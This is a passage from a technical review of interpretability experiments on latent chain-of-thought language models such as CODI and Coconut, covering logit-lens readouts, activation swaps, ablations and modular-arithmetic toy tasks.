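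The Llama researchers also tested their own templates with the latent phase stopped after one step, two steps and so on. Accuracy rose markedly at the fifth step and was highest there, although the model always had six steps in training.

### Where the 8 and the 16 appear

The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer of every latent position. On the team problem, the 8 stood out at the third latent vector and the 16 at the fifth. The other tokens mostly had very low probabilities and no obvious meaning. Across all 1,000 prompts, the third and fifth vectors gave high probability to the correct values of $S_1$ and $S_2$ respectively. The final answer did not appear, which fits the training, since the written solutions left out the last calculation.

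The model produces seven hidden vectors, including one at the marker that opens the latent phase. The researchers seem to count that one as the first, since they report that the fifth vector matters and the last two don't. By this count, the third and fifth vectors are $e_3$ and $e_5$.

The intermediate values had high probability even on prompts the model got wrong. The model may compute 8 and 16 correctly and then make a mistake in the last addition, or it may never use the two values.

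A follow-up post, *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI*, applied a tuned lens to the same model and the same team problem. A tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer and applies it before the output step. The plain lens again showed 8 and 16. The tuned lens also showed a 10 at odd-numbered latent states, which the post calls the final answer. The correct answer is 24, and 10 is the sum of the three numbers in the prompt, 3 + 5 + 2. The post doesn't explain whether the model printed 10 or the label is a mistake, so this is weak evidence that the latent states contain a finished answer, but the possibility is worth keeping in mind for the swaps.

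### Same values, different values and noise

For the first causal test, the researchers chose 10 combinations of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ and put them into the 20 templates. They overwrote one latent vector at a time with an average over other prompts that had the same intermediate values, an average over prompts that had different values, or a random vector.

At the third and fifth vectors, the different-value averages lowered accuracy noticeably, while the same-value averages left it unchanged. At the other positions, neither kind of average affected accuracy. Random vectors in the last two positions did not lower accuracy either, so the model seems to have stopped using the latent chain by then.

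The unchanged accuracy shows that the model's performance doesn't depend on names, wording or other details that averaging removes from the third or fifth vector. The drop with different values shows that it does depend on something at these two positions that varies with the intermediate values.

However, several other quantities vary with the intermediate values. A prompt that shares both the 8 and the 16 with the team problem must also have $Z = 2$, and if it uses the same equations, its answer is also 24. So if the same-value averages matched both numbers, they also preserved the recruiting rate and the final answer. A stricter test would hold $S_1$ fixed and let the rest vary, as the pair (3, 5, 2) and (2, 6, 5) does.

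The drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether the model gave the predicted new answer, such as 30 for a team of 10. The researchers checked for specific new answers only at the fifth vector, so there is no further evidence about $S_1$.

### Setting the second intermediate value

To test $S_2$, they computed averaged vectors for particular values of $S_2$ and inserted them at the fifth position. They then counted how often the model gave its original answer and how often it gave the answer implied by the new $S_2$. For example, if the team problem receives a vector for $S_2 = 30$, $S_1$ stays at 8 and the implied answer is 8 + 30 = 38.

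They compared five conditions:

- no patch
- an average over prompts from the same template
- an average over prompts from other templates
- a patch of the latent vector together with the residual stream at every layer of the fifth position
- a random vector

The model almost never gave the predicted answer without a patch. It gave that answer much more often with any of the three value-carrying patches than with either no patch or a random vector. The researchers plot the rates but don't state them in the text, and they describe the frequency of changed answers as not very high. They point out that the prompt still contains the original numbers, which the patched model can use.

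Even at a modest rate, these answers are better evidence than the drop in accuracy, because disruption alone would rarely produce 38. The random vectors provide a rough estimate of how rarely. The answers also count against the rival formula, $(X + Y) \times (1 + Z)$, which does not predict 38. So on at least some prompts, the model seems to have a usable $S_2$ at the fifth position and to add it to something close to $S_1$.

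The average from other templates would be the strongest evidence here, because if it works, the model represents 30 in a similar way whether the story is about recruits or something else. Patching every layer is less selective, but the prediction is still 38 because $S_2$ is the last intermediate variable.

A random vector is a rather weak control, because the model never produces anything like it. Averaging the fifth vector over prompts with all values of $S_2$ would have given a stronger one. That average resembles an ordinary fifth vector but encodes no particular number, so it would show how often the model outputs 38 when it receives only a typical state.

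### What averaging changes

An averaged patch keeps what its source problems have in common, while a patch from a single problem such as (4, 6, 3) also contains that problem's team size, recruiting rate and answer.

With numbers from 1 to 10, 26 of the 1,000 possible team problems have $S_2 = 30$:

| Team size $S_1$ | Recruits per member $Z$ | Number of problems | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
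| 3 | 10 | 2 | 33 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 35 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 36 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 | 40 |
| 15 | 2 | 6 | 45 |

None of the source problems has the answer 38, so a model that answers 38 after receiving the average of their latent states can't be copying a finished answer, even if the follow-up post is right that the latent states contain such answers. The model has to combine the 30 with the 8 from the base problem. An average therefore rules out copying more clearly than a single source does.

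How well the averaged vector isolates a value depends on how varied the prompts are. If every prompt in the average uses 4, 6 and 3, only the wording cancels out, and the vector still encodes a team of 10 and a rate of 3. This could easily happen for some values with just 10 combinations of numbers, as in the researchers' first test.

Averaging also makes the success rate harder to compare with an IIA. Unrelated detail in an individual source state can make a swap fail. Averaging removes that detail, so an averaged vector may succeed where most single swaps fail. The outcomes also aren't independent, because each averaged vector is patched into many base prompts. Two hundred prompts patched with 10 vectors provide less evidence than 200 separate pairs would, particularly if one of the 10 vectors is unusually good or bad.

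### Taking the numbers out of the prompt

The Llama researchers noticed that the model does part of the calculation while it processes the question. Intermediate results and even final answers were partly visible in the activations on the prompt. The researchers removed the numbers from the prompt to find out what the latent states can do without this earlier computation.

For each template, they made 50 versions with different numbers and averaged the model's activations across them. They then replaced the activations on the original prompt with this average, a step called mean ablation. The average preserves the structure of the task, for example that a team grows in two rounds, but averages out the specific numbers 3, 5 and 2. The model almost never answered correctly after mean ablation.

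Next they inserted the original latent states from the intact problem into the run, and accuracy recovered to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact prompts. Accuracy also recovered to about 20% with latent states averaged over other prompts that had the same intermediate values, but it didn't recover at all with averages from prompts with different values.

Under the hypothesized algorithm, a model can reach 24 from an 8 at the third position and a 16 at the fifth, without access to the 3, the 5 or the 2. The 20% figure therefore suggests that the latent states contain enough to finish the problem on somewhat more than a third of the prompts the model normally solves, assuming the recovered prompts are among them. The most striking result is that averaged states do as well as the original ones, since averaging removes most of what the originals contain apart from the values.

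This tests sufficiency, whereas the earlier patches tested whether the states affect the answer in their normal setting. It isn't an interchange intervention, because no values of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ in the algorithm correspond to a blurred prompt. It also can't show that the model computes $S_2$ from $S_1$, because the researchers supplied both values, and without $Z$ in the prompt the model would have had trouble doing the multiplication itself.

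The remaining 35 points are hard to attribute. The model may normally get part of the answer from the prompt, or the averaged activations may be so unusual that the model handles even good latent states badly.

The different-value condition could have tested the hypothesized algorithm more directly. If the inserted states all come from problems with $S_1 = 10$ and $S_2 = 30$, the model should answer 40. Counting those answers would have tested the algorithm's prediction with little influence from the prompt. The experiment counted only correct answers to the original problem, which shows that the wrong values don't help, but one would expect that under almost any account of the latent states.

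### Storage and computation in GPT-2

The researchers learned late in their project of a similar study, *Scratchpad Thinking*, on the GPT-2 version of CODI. It proposes that even-numbered latent steps serve as a scratchpad that stores numbers, while odd-numbered steps carry out operations on them.

The evidence comes from attention patterns, patching, and sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a hidden vector into a few active features. Intervening on the features that represent numbers hurt accuracy most at the storage steps. When the model had to answer early, accuracy jumped after the computation steps, roughly as expected if each odd step added a newly computed result. This resembles the jump at the fifth step in the Llama model.

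*TL;DR reproducing CODI attention map interpretability results with a dashboard*, a small reproduction, found that odd-numbered latent states in GPT-2 mostly attended to the two numbers in a calculation, averaged over all layers and heads. The logit lens decoded the result of the calculation from these states. Even-numbered states decoded to apparently random characters and attended most strongly to the state just before them. Later calculations attended to these even-numbered states to get their inputs. If that is right, the even-numbered states store intermediate results in a form that the logit lens can't decode.

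This appears to conflict with the Llama experiment, where the readable vectors, the third and fifth, were also the ones that mattered. Numbering may explain part of the difference. If *Scratchpad Thinking* starts counting after the opening marker, its second and fourth steps produce the vectors that the Llama researchers call the third and fifth. The two studies would then agree on which positions are most sensitive to intervention, though they might still disagree on which are readable. The models also differ in size and training data. The Llama researchers consider the results largely consistent.

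Alternation is a weaker claim than the hypothesized algorithm because it specifies only the role of each step, not what the answer should be when a stored number changes. Aswal and colleagues also found step-wise alternation in comparison models that never had CODI's latent training, so we can learn little about latent reasoning from the pattern alone.

One could use the alternation between storage and computation states to test the algorithm by swapping a storage state and checking whether the answer is 30, then swapping the computation state that follows it. If that step has already multiplied, replacing its output with one from a source problem should change $S_2$ and give 38. If it only copies $S_1$ for later use, the same swap should change the team size instead.

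### Transplanting a whole chain

Chang and colleagues studied larger models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained with both Coconut and CODI. They first showed that the latent states resemble written reasoning. A linear map could predict the hidden state at the end of a written step from an average of neighbouring latent states. When they decoded such averages directly, the top token was correct 38% of the time.

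In their whole-sequence transplants, where the replacement comes from a donor problem, they measured both how many answers flipped and how the log-probability of the target answer $y^*$ changed,

$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^* \mid \text{changed sequence}) - \log p(y^* \mid \text{original sequence}).$$

For comparison, they did the same with written reasoning.

| Intervention | Answers flipped | $\Delta \log p$ | Directional score |
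|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent states | 10.7% | −0.15 | not given |
| Transplant the latent sequence | 2.5% | −0.05 | 48.3% |
| Transplant written reasoning | 95.0% | −4.51 | 30.0% |

A change of −0.05 in log-probability means that the target answer kept about 95% of its former probability. After a transplant of written reasoning, it kept about 1%. Transplanting the latent states therefore hardly affected the outcome, and had less effect than removing them.

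Chang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the directional score that latent sequences carry transferable reasoning plans. They describe the underlying test as whether the answer shifts toward the donor's, but they give no formula. If the base answer is 24 and the donor's is 40, a shift could mean that the model answers 26, which is numerically closer to 40. It could also mean that the probability of 40 rises from 0.1% to 0.2% while the model still answers 24.

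On either interpretation, 48.3% is hard to read as a success, since chance would give about 50% if shifts toward and away from the donor were equally likely. The 30.0% for written reasoning is also puzzling, because a model that has just read another problem's full solution would presumably tend to print that solution's answer. Transplanting random vectors and scoring the results the same way would have provided a baseline. The 2.5% and the −0.05 are easier to interpret, and they suggest a small effect.

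Their other interventions show that the latent states can influence the output. They made small changes to an early latent state to push the model toward the correct answer. This flipped 21.5% of answers when they turned the vector toward a state from a similar solved problem, and 24.1% when they followed the gradient. But an edit optimized for an answer doesn't show what the state held before the edit.

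cds-jb ran comparable transplants on the 8-billion-parameter CODI model, with all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, and recorded the donor's answer directly. Each donor was simply a neighbouring problem in the same batch.

| Latent states replaced | Model's own problem correct | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 1.0% |
| All six | 44.2% | 1.1% |
| Third only | 46.9% | 0.9% |
| Fourth only | 47.6% | 1.3% |

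Replacing any one of the other four states changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Deleting all six left accuracy at 47.0%, and replacing them left it 2.8 points lower. This is the reverse of what Chang and colleagues found, although the difference is only about 37 problems. The model never gave the donor's answer noticeably more often than it would by coincidence, and cds-jb concludes that latent states from another problem corrupt the calculation without steering it toward that problem's answer.

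However, most of these swaps should not be judged by whether the model gives the donor's answer. For example, a donor problem might have intermediate results 10 and 30 and end with a subtraction, so that its answer is 20. If its latent states are swapped into the team problem, they may supply the 10 and the 30, while the prompt still calls for an addition to find the size of the team. A model that uses both will answer 40, which the count above would record as corruption because it matches neither the model's original answer nor the donor's. This mixture is quite likely in CODI, because its training leaves the last calculation out of the written solutions that the latent states replace.

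When only one state is swapped, the donor's answer is an even less suitable target. cds-jb froze the later latent states, so for $S_1$ in the team problem the prediction would be 26. Swaps between two unrelated GSM8K problems usually have no such prediction, because the third state may hold a number of apples in one problem and a price in the other. Latent states could therefore store intermediate values despite the low donor rate, but they could also store something else and still produce the loss in accuracy.

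Both sets of transplants would be more informative if the problems shared a template, and more so if the experimenter replaced only part of the chain at a time. With the source (4, 6, 3) and the base (3, 5, 2), replacing only the first three latent states and recomputing the rest should give 30. Replacing only the last three should give 38, provided the model takes $S_1$ from the third state. Replacing all six can't separate the two variables in this way.

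## Swap experiments on sequences with known intermediate states

Liang and Pan ran their swaps on the remainder task mentioned earlier, which has no wording to vary. An input is a list of numbers from 1 to 49, and the running state follows the rule

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50},$$

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. For the input (4, 9, 7), $s_2$ is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. Then 37 × 7 + 1 = 260, which leaves a remainder of 10, so the answer is $s_3 = 10$. Each update is a hop, so this is a two-hop problem, and $s_2$ is its one intermediate variable.

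They trained a small CODI network on this task alone. It has three layers, two attention heads per layer and six latent steps. An opening marker comes before the latent steps, and a closing marker and an answer marker come after them.

### The effect of a swap at each position

Liang and Pan paired inputs that share $x_3$ but differ in $s_2$ and in the answer. For the base (4, 9, 7), a suitable source is (6, 3, 7), which has an $s_2$ of 19 and an answer of 34. They replaced the base's residual stream with the source's at one position at a time, and recorded how often the answer changed and how often it became the source's answer.

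A separate experiment without swaps blocked the answer position from attending to the latent steps and both markers, except for one position left open. The numbers in the question stayed visible. When no position was left open, accuracy on problems the network normally solves fell from 100% to 3.8%.

| Position | Swap changes the answer | Swap gives the source's answer | Accuracy with only this position open |
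|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 98.7% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent step 3 | about half | – | 94% |
| Latent step 4 | – | – | 80% |
| Latent step 5 | – | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | – | 0% | 28% |
| Closing marker | – | 0% | 4% |

(Liang and Pan don't state the values marked with a dash.)

The early swaps worked very well. With 50 possible answers, a swap that only scrambled the answer would match the source problem's answer about 2% of the time. At step 2, another 19.5% of swaps gave an answer that belonged to neither problem, possibly because the network combined the new value with copies of the old one at earlier positions.

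The logit lens finds $s_2$ at all six steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and linear probes recover it almost perfectly at each one. Neither method shows step 5 mattering less than step 1. But replacing the state at step 5 almost never produces the source's answer, so the late copies of $s_2$ can be decoded but no longer drive the answer.

The late copies are still useful, since the network solves 47% of the problems when step 5 is the only open position. Late swaps probably miss this because they leave the earlier copies in place. If the network recomputes the later steps after a swap, as is usual, a swap at step 1 can change all six latent states. But a swap at step 5 leaves the old $s_2$ at steps 1 to 4, where the answer position can still read it. The success rate would therefore fall from early to late steps even if the answer position relied on every copy equally.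 To test step 5, one could swap it while blocking the answer position from reading the earlier steps.

Redundancy doesn't explain everything, since accuracy with one open position falls from 97% at step 2 to 28% at step 6, while the probes decode the value about equally well at both steps. The network seems less able to use the value as the chain goes on.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) reports a much clearer case of this in looped transformers, which pass all positions through the same layers repeatedly. The networks had to follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. In one design, the network's representation of an entity was still decodable 96.9% of the time after extra passes, but a score for the correct next entity fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed direction to the state raised the score to 0.698, so the information was still present but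 in a form the next step couldn't use. Nobody has tested whether a similar direction would make CODI's late copies usable again.

### Where the network computes $s_2$

The swap has its strongest effect at the opening marker, before the network has produced any latent state. The last layer's output there becomes the first latent state, so a change at the marker can spread through the whole chain. This also explains why the marker does so badly as the only open position. Almost no information goes directly from the marker to the answer position, and $s_2$ travels through the latent steps instead.

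The clean-into-corrupted patches support the same conclusion. Doubling the 9 in (4, 9, 7) to 18, for example, changes $s_2$ to 23 and the answer to 12. Restoring the clean activation at the marker after the second layer recovered the original answer in every case. Patches at step 1 recovered about 80%, patches at step 2 recovered about 70% in the earlier layers, and patches at later latent steps recovered nothing.

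These interventions don't show that the network has already multiplied by the time it reaches the marker. A state that stored 4 and 9 separately, to multiply later, would pass the same tests. The probes provide evidence that the multiplication has happened, because $s_2$ becomes decodable at the marker after layer 2. In the team problem, a linear probe could have added two stored numbers itself, but the remainder of a product is not a linear function of its factors, so a linear probe is unlikely to find $s_2$ unless the network has computed it.

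If so, the network does the first multiplication while it processes the question and the second at the answer marker, and in between the latent states mostly carry the 37. Liang and Pan conclude that six latent steps are more than this task needs. One can go further and say that the two-hop results give no evidence that the latent loop computes anything. It stores a value, and the answer depends on that value, but the network could have produced it without any latent steps. In fact, a plain transformer of the same size, which Liang and Pan trained without latent steps, also developed decodable running states on a five-hop version of the task. Each state appeared at the position of the next input number. (In a five-layer version of the plain transformer, they mostly disappeared.)

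The Llama version of CODI also did part of its arithmetic while processing the prompt, so this early computation isn't limited to the toy task.

### What the shared last number leaves open

Because the two inputs share $x_3$, the swaps alone can't show whether the state carries $s_2$ or the finished answer. In the example, either would give 34.

Patches on inputs with a corrupted $x_3$ help distinguish these two cases. Doubling the last number changes (4, 9, 7) to (4, 9, 14) and the answer from 10 to 19, but leaves $s_2$ at 37. Patching in a clean latent state that contains only $s_2$ therefore doesn't change the corrupted run's answer, whereas patching in one that contains the finished answer should restore it to 10.

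| What the latent state contributes | Swap from (6, 3, 7) into (4, 9, 7) | Patch from (4, 9, 7) into (4, 9, 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 19 |
| $s_2$ | 34 | 19 |
| The finished answer | 34 | 10 |

The patches recovered the clean answer in 0% of cases at each of the six latent steps, but in 100% of cases at the answer position after the second layer. Replacing the state at step 1 transferred a change in $s_2$ about 80% of the time but never transferred a change in $x_3$, so the early latent states almost certainly don't work by carrying a finished answer. Consistent with this, the probes could decode $x_3$ at the closing and answer markers but not at the latent steps.

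The same result is also evidence against a different algorithm. The answer also equals $x_1 \times (x_2x_3) + x_3 + 1$, so a network could multiply the last two numbers first and never compute $s_2$. Its intermediate value would then depend on $x_3$, and patching that value back in should have recovered some of the answers.

The case is a little weaker for the opening marker, where the swaps worked best, because the 0% applies to the latent steps and the network has already read $x_3$ when it reaches the marker. Recovery at the marker was presumably small, since Liang and Pan describe recovery as concentrated at the answer position.

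A source with a different last number would have tested the prediction directly. With (6, 3, 3), whose answer is 8, a state that carries $s_2$ would still give 34 in the base, while one that carries the finished answer would give 8. Liang and colleagues made this kind of swap in a looped transformer that keeps the current entity at one fixed position. They moved that position's state from a source into a base with a different next relation. The network should then apply the base's relation to the source's entity. It did so in 100% of the scored cases at the fifth hop and in 95.2% at the fourteenth, although training never went beyond 11 hops. They scored the entity decoded right after the swap, not the final answer. The result shows that the design is practical, but in a different architecture, so the direct test is still missing for CODI.

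### Longer chains

Liang and Pan also trained CODI on problems with 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 31 hops, and on a second task described below, in which each input picks a function from a fixed set. They swapped states only on the two-hop problems, so there is less evidence about the harder tasks.

| Task | Intermediate states that are decodable | Patching at latent steps | State swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops, mod 50 | $s_2$ | Recovers changes to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Yes |
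| 3 hops, mod 50 | $s_2$, later $s_3$ | Recovers changes to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | No |
| 4 or more hops, mod 50 | Only the last one or two | Some recovery, mostly for later inputs | No |
| Long chains, prime modulus | None reliably | Not reported | No |
| Function composition, 2 or 3 hops | All | Recovers changes before the last function | No |
| Function composition, 7 or 9 hops | The last one or none | Not reported | No |

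The three-hop network comes closest to computing the chain step by step. $s_2$ is decodable early in the latent phase, and $s_3$ becomes most decodable near the closing marker. The patching results follow the same order. Changes to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are recoverable at the first latent steps, a change to $x_3$ mainly at the closing marker, and a change to $x_4$ at the answer position. This pattern appeared in most training runs, but in some only $s_3$ was decodable.

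Even here, the latent steps may store intermediate results more than they compute them. If $x_3$ has its effect at the closing marker, the second multiplication happens at the end of the latent phase, and the six steps before it mostly hold $s_2$.

With four or more hops, the full chain of states is no longer decodable. Usually only $s_n$, the state just before the answer, is decodable, and sometimes $s_{n-1}$ as well. In a five-hop problem, for example, $s_4$ appeared in the early latent steps and $s_5$ towards the end. On 31-hop problems, Liang and Pan varied the number of latent steps from 1 to 20, the number of layers from 2 to 7 and the number of heads from 2 to 8, and still found mainly the last one or two states.

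The late states were still decodable after training without the distillation term, but not after training without both that term and the teacher's loss on the written states. So the late states seem to come from training the same network to write the states out, rather than from matching hidden vectors before the answer.

The earlier states are missing from the readouts, but this is weak evidence that the latent chain lacks them, since readouts can miss a value. A swap on a four-hop problem could test for $s_3$. Suppose the base has $s_3 = 3$, $x_4 = 3$ and $x_5 = 7$, so that $s_4 = 10$ and the answer is 21. The source has $s_3 = 6$ and $x_4 = 9$, so that $s_4 = 5$. Moving $s_3$ from the source to the base should give 34, and moving $s_4$ should give 36. If no latent position gave 34 while some gave 36, we could be more confident that the latent chain contains only the end of the calculation.

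### Why the modulus matters

When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and even $s_n$ could no longer be decoded at the latent steps. They attribute this to how much information each update erases.

An update with the input $x$ merges the running states into groups of $\gcd(x, m)$, the greatest common divisor of $x$ and the modulus $m$. Later updates cannot recover the differences between states within a group. If $m$ is prime, $\gcd(x, m) = 1$ for every $x$ from 1 to $m - 1$, so no two states ever merge and every earlier number continues to affect the running state.

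For $m = 50$, 29 of the 49 possible inputs merge some states, so in a long chain only 0.7 inputs on average come after the last merging input. Liang and Pan argue that the network can then predict the answer from a coarse summary of the early inputs and the exact values of the last few. If so, the network would not need a full record of the chain, and a latent state might hold only the group that $s_n$ belongs to. The latent state would then match a coarser variable than $s_n$.

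The summary still has to be fairly detailed, though. Of those 29 inputs, 20 merge states only in pairs, which leaves 25 possible results. A second such input straight afterwards merges nothing more. The first one leaves only odd states, because it adds 1 to an even product, and the two states in a pair always differ by 25, so they can't both be odd.

One can check the account against the accuracies that Liang and Pan report for ten moduli. If all states are equally likely, an update that merges them in groups of $d$ erases $\log_2 d$ bits. The second column below gives the average number of bits erased over all possible inputs. The accuracies are for networks with three layers and two heads, on sequences of up to 32 tokens.

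| Modulus | Average bits erased per update | CODI | No chain of thought | Written chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.38 | 91.07% | 45.62% | 100.00% |
| 42 | 1.33 | 66.40% | 35.73% | 100.00% |
| 45 | 1.07 | 67.05% | 39.94% | 100.00% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 43.95% | 25.81% | 100.00% |
| 44 | 0.96 | 34.19% | 18.44% | 97.30% |
| 46 | 0.59 | 16.74% | 5.93% | 93.60% |
| 49 | 0.35 | 19.97% | 8.50% | 100.00% |
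| 41 (prime) | 0 | 8.67% | 5.44% | 100.00% |
| 43 (prime) | 0 | 8.59% | 5.31% | 28.66% |
| 47 (prime) | 0 | 8.31% | 2.08% | 90.85% |

CODI's accuracy follows the amount of erased information much more closely than it follows whether the modulus is prime or composite. For example, 49 is composite, but only multiples of 7 merge any states, and CODI does poorly on it. This supports the idea that erasure makes the task easier for CODI. But the plain transformer without a chain of thought follows nearly the same order, so the effect isn't specific to latent reasoning. The network with a written chain of thought is mostly unaffected. Its 28.66% accuracy at modulus 43 is an outlier that compressibility doesn't explain, since it does well at 41 and 47.

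These accuracies also limit what one can conclude from the missing $s_n$. The logit lens results average over all test inputs, and a network that fails more than 90% of its problems has usually not computed the correct $s_n$, so there is no reason to expect that value in its latent states. The results for prime moduli therefore show that CODI failed to learn the task, but give little evidence about which algorithm it uses when it succeeds.

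### Replacing arithmetic with arbitrary functions

To test whether the effect depends on modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan built a task called finite-state function composition. It has 50 states and a fixed set of eight functions, each a random table that assigns a next state to every state. An input gives a starting state and a list of functions to apply in order. Some functions send all 50 states to different states and so preserve all information. Others merge states, so their outputs include only 1 to 49 of the 50 states. Liang and Pan can set the share of information-preserving functions anywhere from 0 to 100%, without using primes or common divisors.

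With two to four hops, the intermediate states were decodable at every setting, even when no function merged states. On two- and three-hop problems with merging functions, patching again showed that the latent states carry the intermediate value while the last function reaches the answer position directly. With seven or nine hops, only the last intermediate state was decodable when some functions merged states, and none were decodable when no function did.

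So the main pattern doesn't depend on arithmetic. But the five-hop results are harder to explain with this account. When every function merged states, the whole chain of intermediate states was decodable. When only some functions did, only the late states were decodable, and when none did, the chain collapsed. The network therefore skipped least when every function merged states, which is where it should have skipped most if merging made the network more likely to skip early states.

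Liang and Pan answer that merging also makes the task easier, and that a network with enough capacity for the task keeps the full chain. When the task gets too hard, they argue, the network falls back on the late states if merging makes this possible and fails otherwise. This is plausible, but it means merging has two opposing effects. They have no formula that predicts which is stronger for a given task and network, and leave this to future work.

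The later study of looped transformers shows that a network can learn this kind of sequence without merging. One of its two designs generalized to longer chains with the prime modulus 11, though not with the larger primes that Liang and colleagues tried, and its intermediate states were largely decodable. The same design also generalized with modulus 50, so in that architecture too, a network could solve long chains even when its early states were only weakly decodable.

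## Ablations and comparison models as a check on the swaps

If a swap leaves the answer to the team problem at 24, the model may not be using its latent steps. Or it may depend on them, but only as a signal that is the same for every problem. It may also use their contents in a way the hypothesized algorithm doesn't predict.

Simpler interventions can narrow down the possible explanations for a swap's result. Deleting the latent states tests whether the model depends on them. Replacing them with an average state, or with states from an unrelated problem, tests whether the model depends on their content. Comparison models can show whether the latent loop is responsible for the results.

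### Removing the latent steps

Aswal and colleagues used GPT-2 as the base model and trained Coconut and CODI on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a graph search task in which the model has to find where a chain of logical relations leads.

They also trained two comparison models. The pause-token model keeps Coconut's format and training stages, but at each latent position it takes in a learned vector that is the same for every problem, instead of the output of the previous step. Its layers can still attend to the question and compute at these positions, but the result never returns to the first layer. The mixed-stage model keeps Coconut's loop, but with probability 0.3 a training update uses a different stage from the scheduled one.

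| GPT-2 model | Graph search | Latent steps removed | Arithmetic | Latent steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause-token | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

On graph search, removing Coconut's latent steps cost it one problem out of 500. On arithmetic it lost 28 points. (For CODI's arithmetic without latent steps, the detailed results give 24.8% instead of 25.6%.)

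The 28-point drop probably overstates how much the latent steps contribute. Without those steps, Coconut solved 7.7% of the problems, while the GPT-2 model that Hao and colleagues trained only on questions and answers solved 16.5%. Coconut's final training stage always includes latent steps, so part of the drop may come from testing it in an unfamiliar format.

The loss also doesn't have to come from the loop. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, removal lowered Coconut's arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1% and the pause-token model's from 26.8% to 3.9%. The pause-token model has no loop, yet it lost about as much accuracy as Coconut. The gap between the intact models is a better estimate of what the loop adds, and it is about 9 points with GPT-2 and 6 with Llama.

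The mixed-stage GPT-2 model did better without its latent steps. One possible explanation is that its training included written steps throughout, and it went back to writing them out once the latent steps were gone. Its score of 39.1% without latent steps is close to the 41.9% of a model trained on written reasoning. If the model did switch to written steps, we can learn little from this result about what its latent states were doing before the deletion.

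### The same readouts without the loop

The logit lens decodes intermediate results from the comparison models too. Aswal and colleagues measured how often it decoded a result that appears in the reference solution, averaged over all latent positions. They also forced latent positions into models that had never trained with them.

| Model | Decoded, GPT-2 | Decoded, Llama | Arithmetic accuracy, Llama |
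|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| Trained on written reasoning | 28.2% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| Pause-token | 62.1% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 42.1% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 30.2% | 44.6% |

With GPT-2, the pause-token model has the highest rate. With Llama, CODI's rate is no higher than the base model's, which was not trained on latent steps. Mixed-stage Coconut has the lowest rate of the Llama models and is the most accurate of the four with latent positions.

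For CODI on GPT-2, the lens succeeds over 70% of the time at every other position and under 1% of the time in between, a difference lost in the average. But the GPT-2 model trained on written reasoning also alternates, with success rates of 51.6%, 7.1%, 40.6% and 10.3% at its first four positions. On graph search, the pattern that looks like a search through several paths isn't specific to the loop either. After four latent steps, the top-ranked candidate led to the target in 97.3% of cases for the pause-token model and 92.9% for Coconut.

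These results show that a readable 8 is not evidence for the latent loop. The pause-token model may still compute and use an 8 at its extra positions, with its ordinary layers.

Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the results appear in order, with the first at the first latent position, the second at the second, and so on. The match became much worse at later positions, which they take as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. The test seems too strict for a model that alternates. If CODI's second result appears at the third position, as the 70% rates suggest, the test counts it as misplaced even though the order is right.

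The same comparison would help with swaps. Suppose replacing the residual stream at one pause-token position often turns 24 into 30. The hypothesized algorithm might then describe the pause-token model well, but a similar score in Coconut would no longer be evidence that Coconut needs its loop to carry out the algorithm.

### Needed, but interchangeable

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *CALR* that deleting latent states can be badly misleading about what the states contain. They studied two systems that learn latent states from images of written solutions. RoT has continuous latent states, like Coconut and CODI, while DLR-SFT picks each state from a finite set of codes. For each system, they changed only the latent states and measured accuracy.

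| Latent states | RoT | DLR-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Deleted | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Replaced by random vectors of the same length | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Taken from another problem | 0.42 | about 0.53 |
| The same constant states for every problem | 0.43 | about 0.53 |

RoT does as well with latent states from a different problem as with its own, even though it fails almost completely without them. It needs suitable vectors at these positions, but they don't have to contain anything about the problem it is solving. Wei and colleagues also decoded the native states and recovered no chain of reasoning from them. Without the swap, the first three rows would have suggested that RoT reasons in its latent states.

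In DLR-SFT, the intermediate reasoning is decodable, but the model answers from the question and hardly uses the latent states. When the researchers hid the question from the part of the model that produces the answer and left the latent states in place, accuracy fell to 0.01.

RoT also confirms that random vectors are a weak control for content, because they broke the model while states with the wrong content did no harm.

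Wei and colleagues blame the training objective. The model receives the question and the latent states together when it predicts the answer, and a separate loss term trains the states to resemble a written solution. Training can satisfy both terms without making the answer depend on what the states contain. Coconut and CODI also have access to the question when they predict the answer, so their training doesn't rule out the same outcome.

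They propose two requirements for latent reasoning: deleting the states must change the answer distribution, and a decoder must be able to recover a valid solution from the states. Even together, these requirements are too weak. A model could depend on its latent positions, as RoT does, and have decodable states, as DLR-SFT does, without using the decodable content. The replacement test checks whether the model uses that content, but it isn't part of their formal criterion.

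In the team problem, a model like RoT would keep answering 24 after a swap from any source. The IIA for $S_1$ would correctly be near zero, whereas a deletion test would have wrongly suggested that the latent states were doing the arithmetic.

### Swapped states and shortcuts in Coconut

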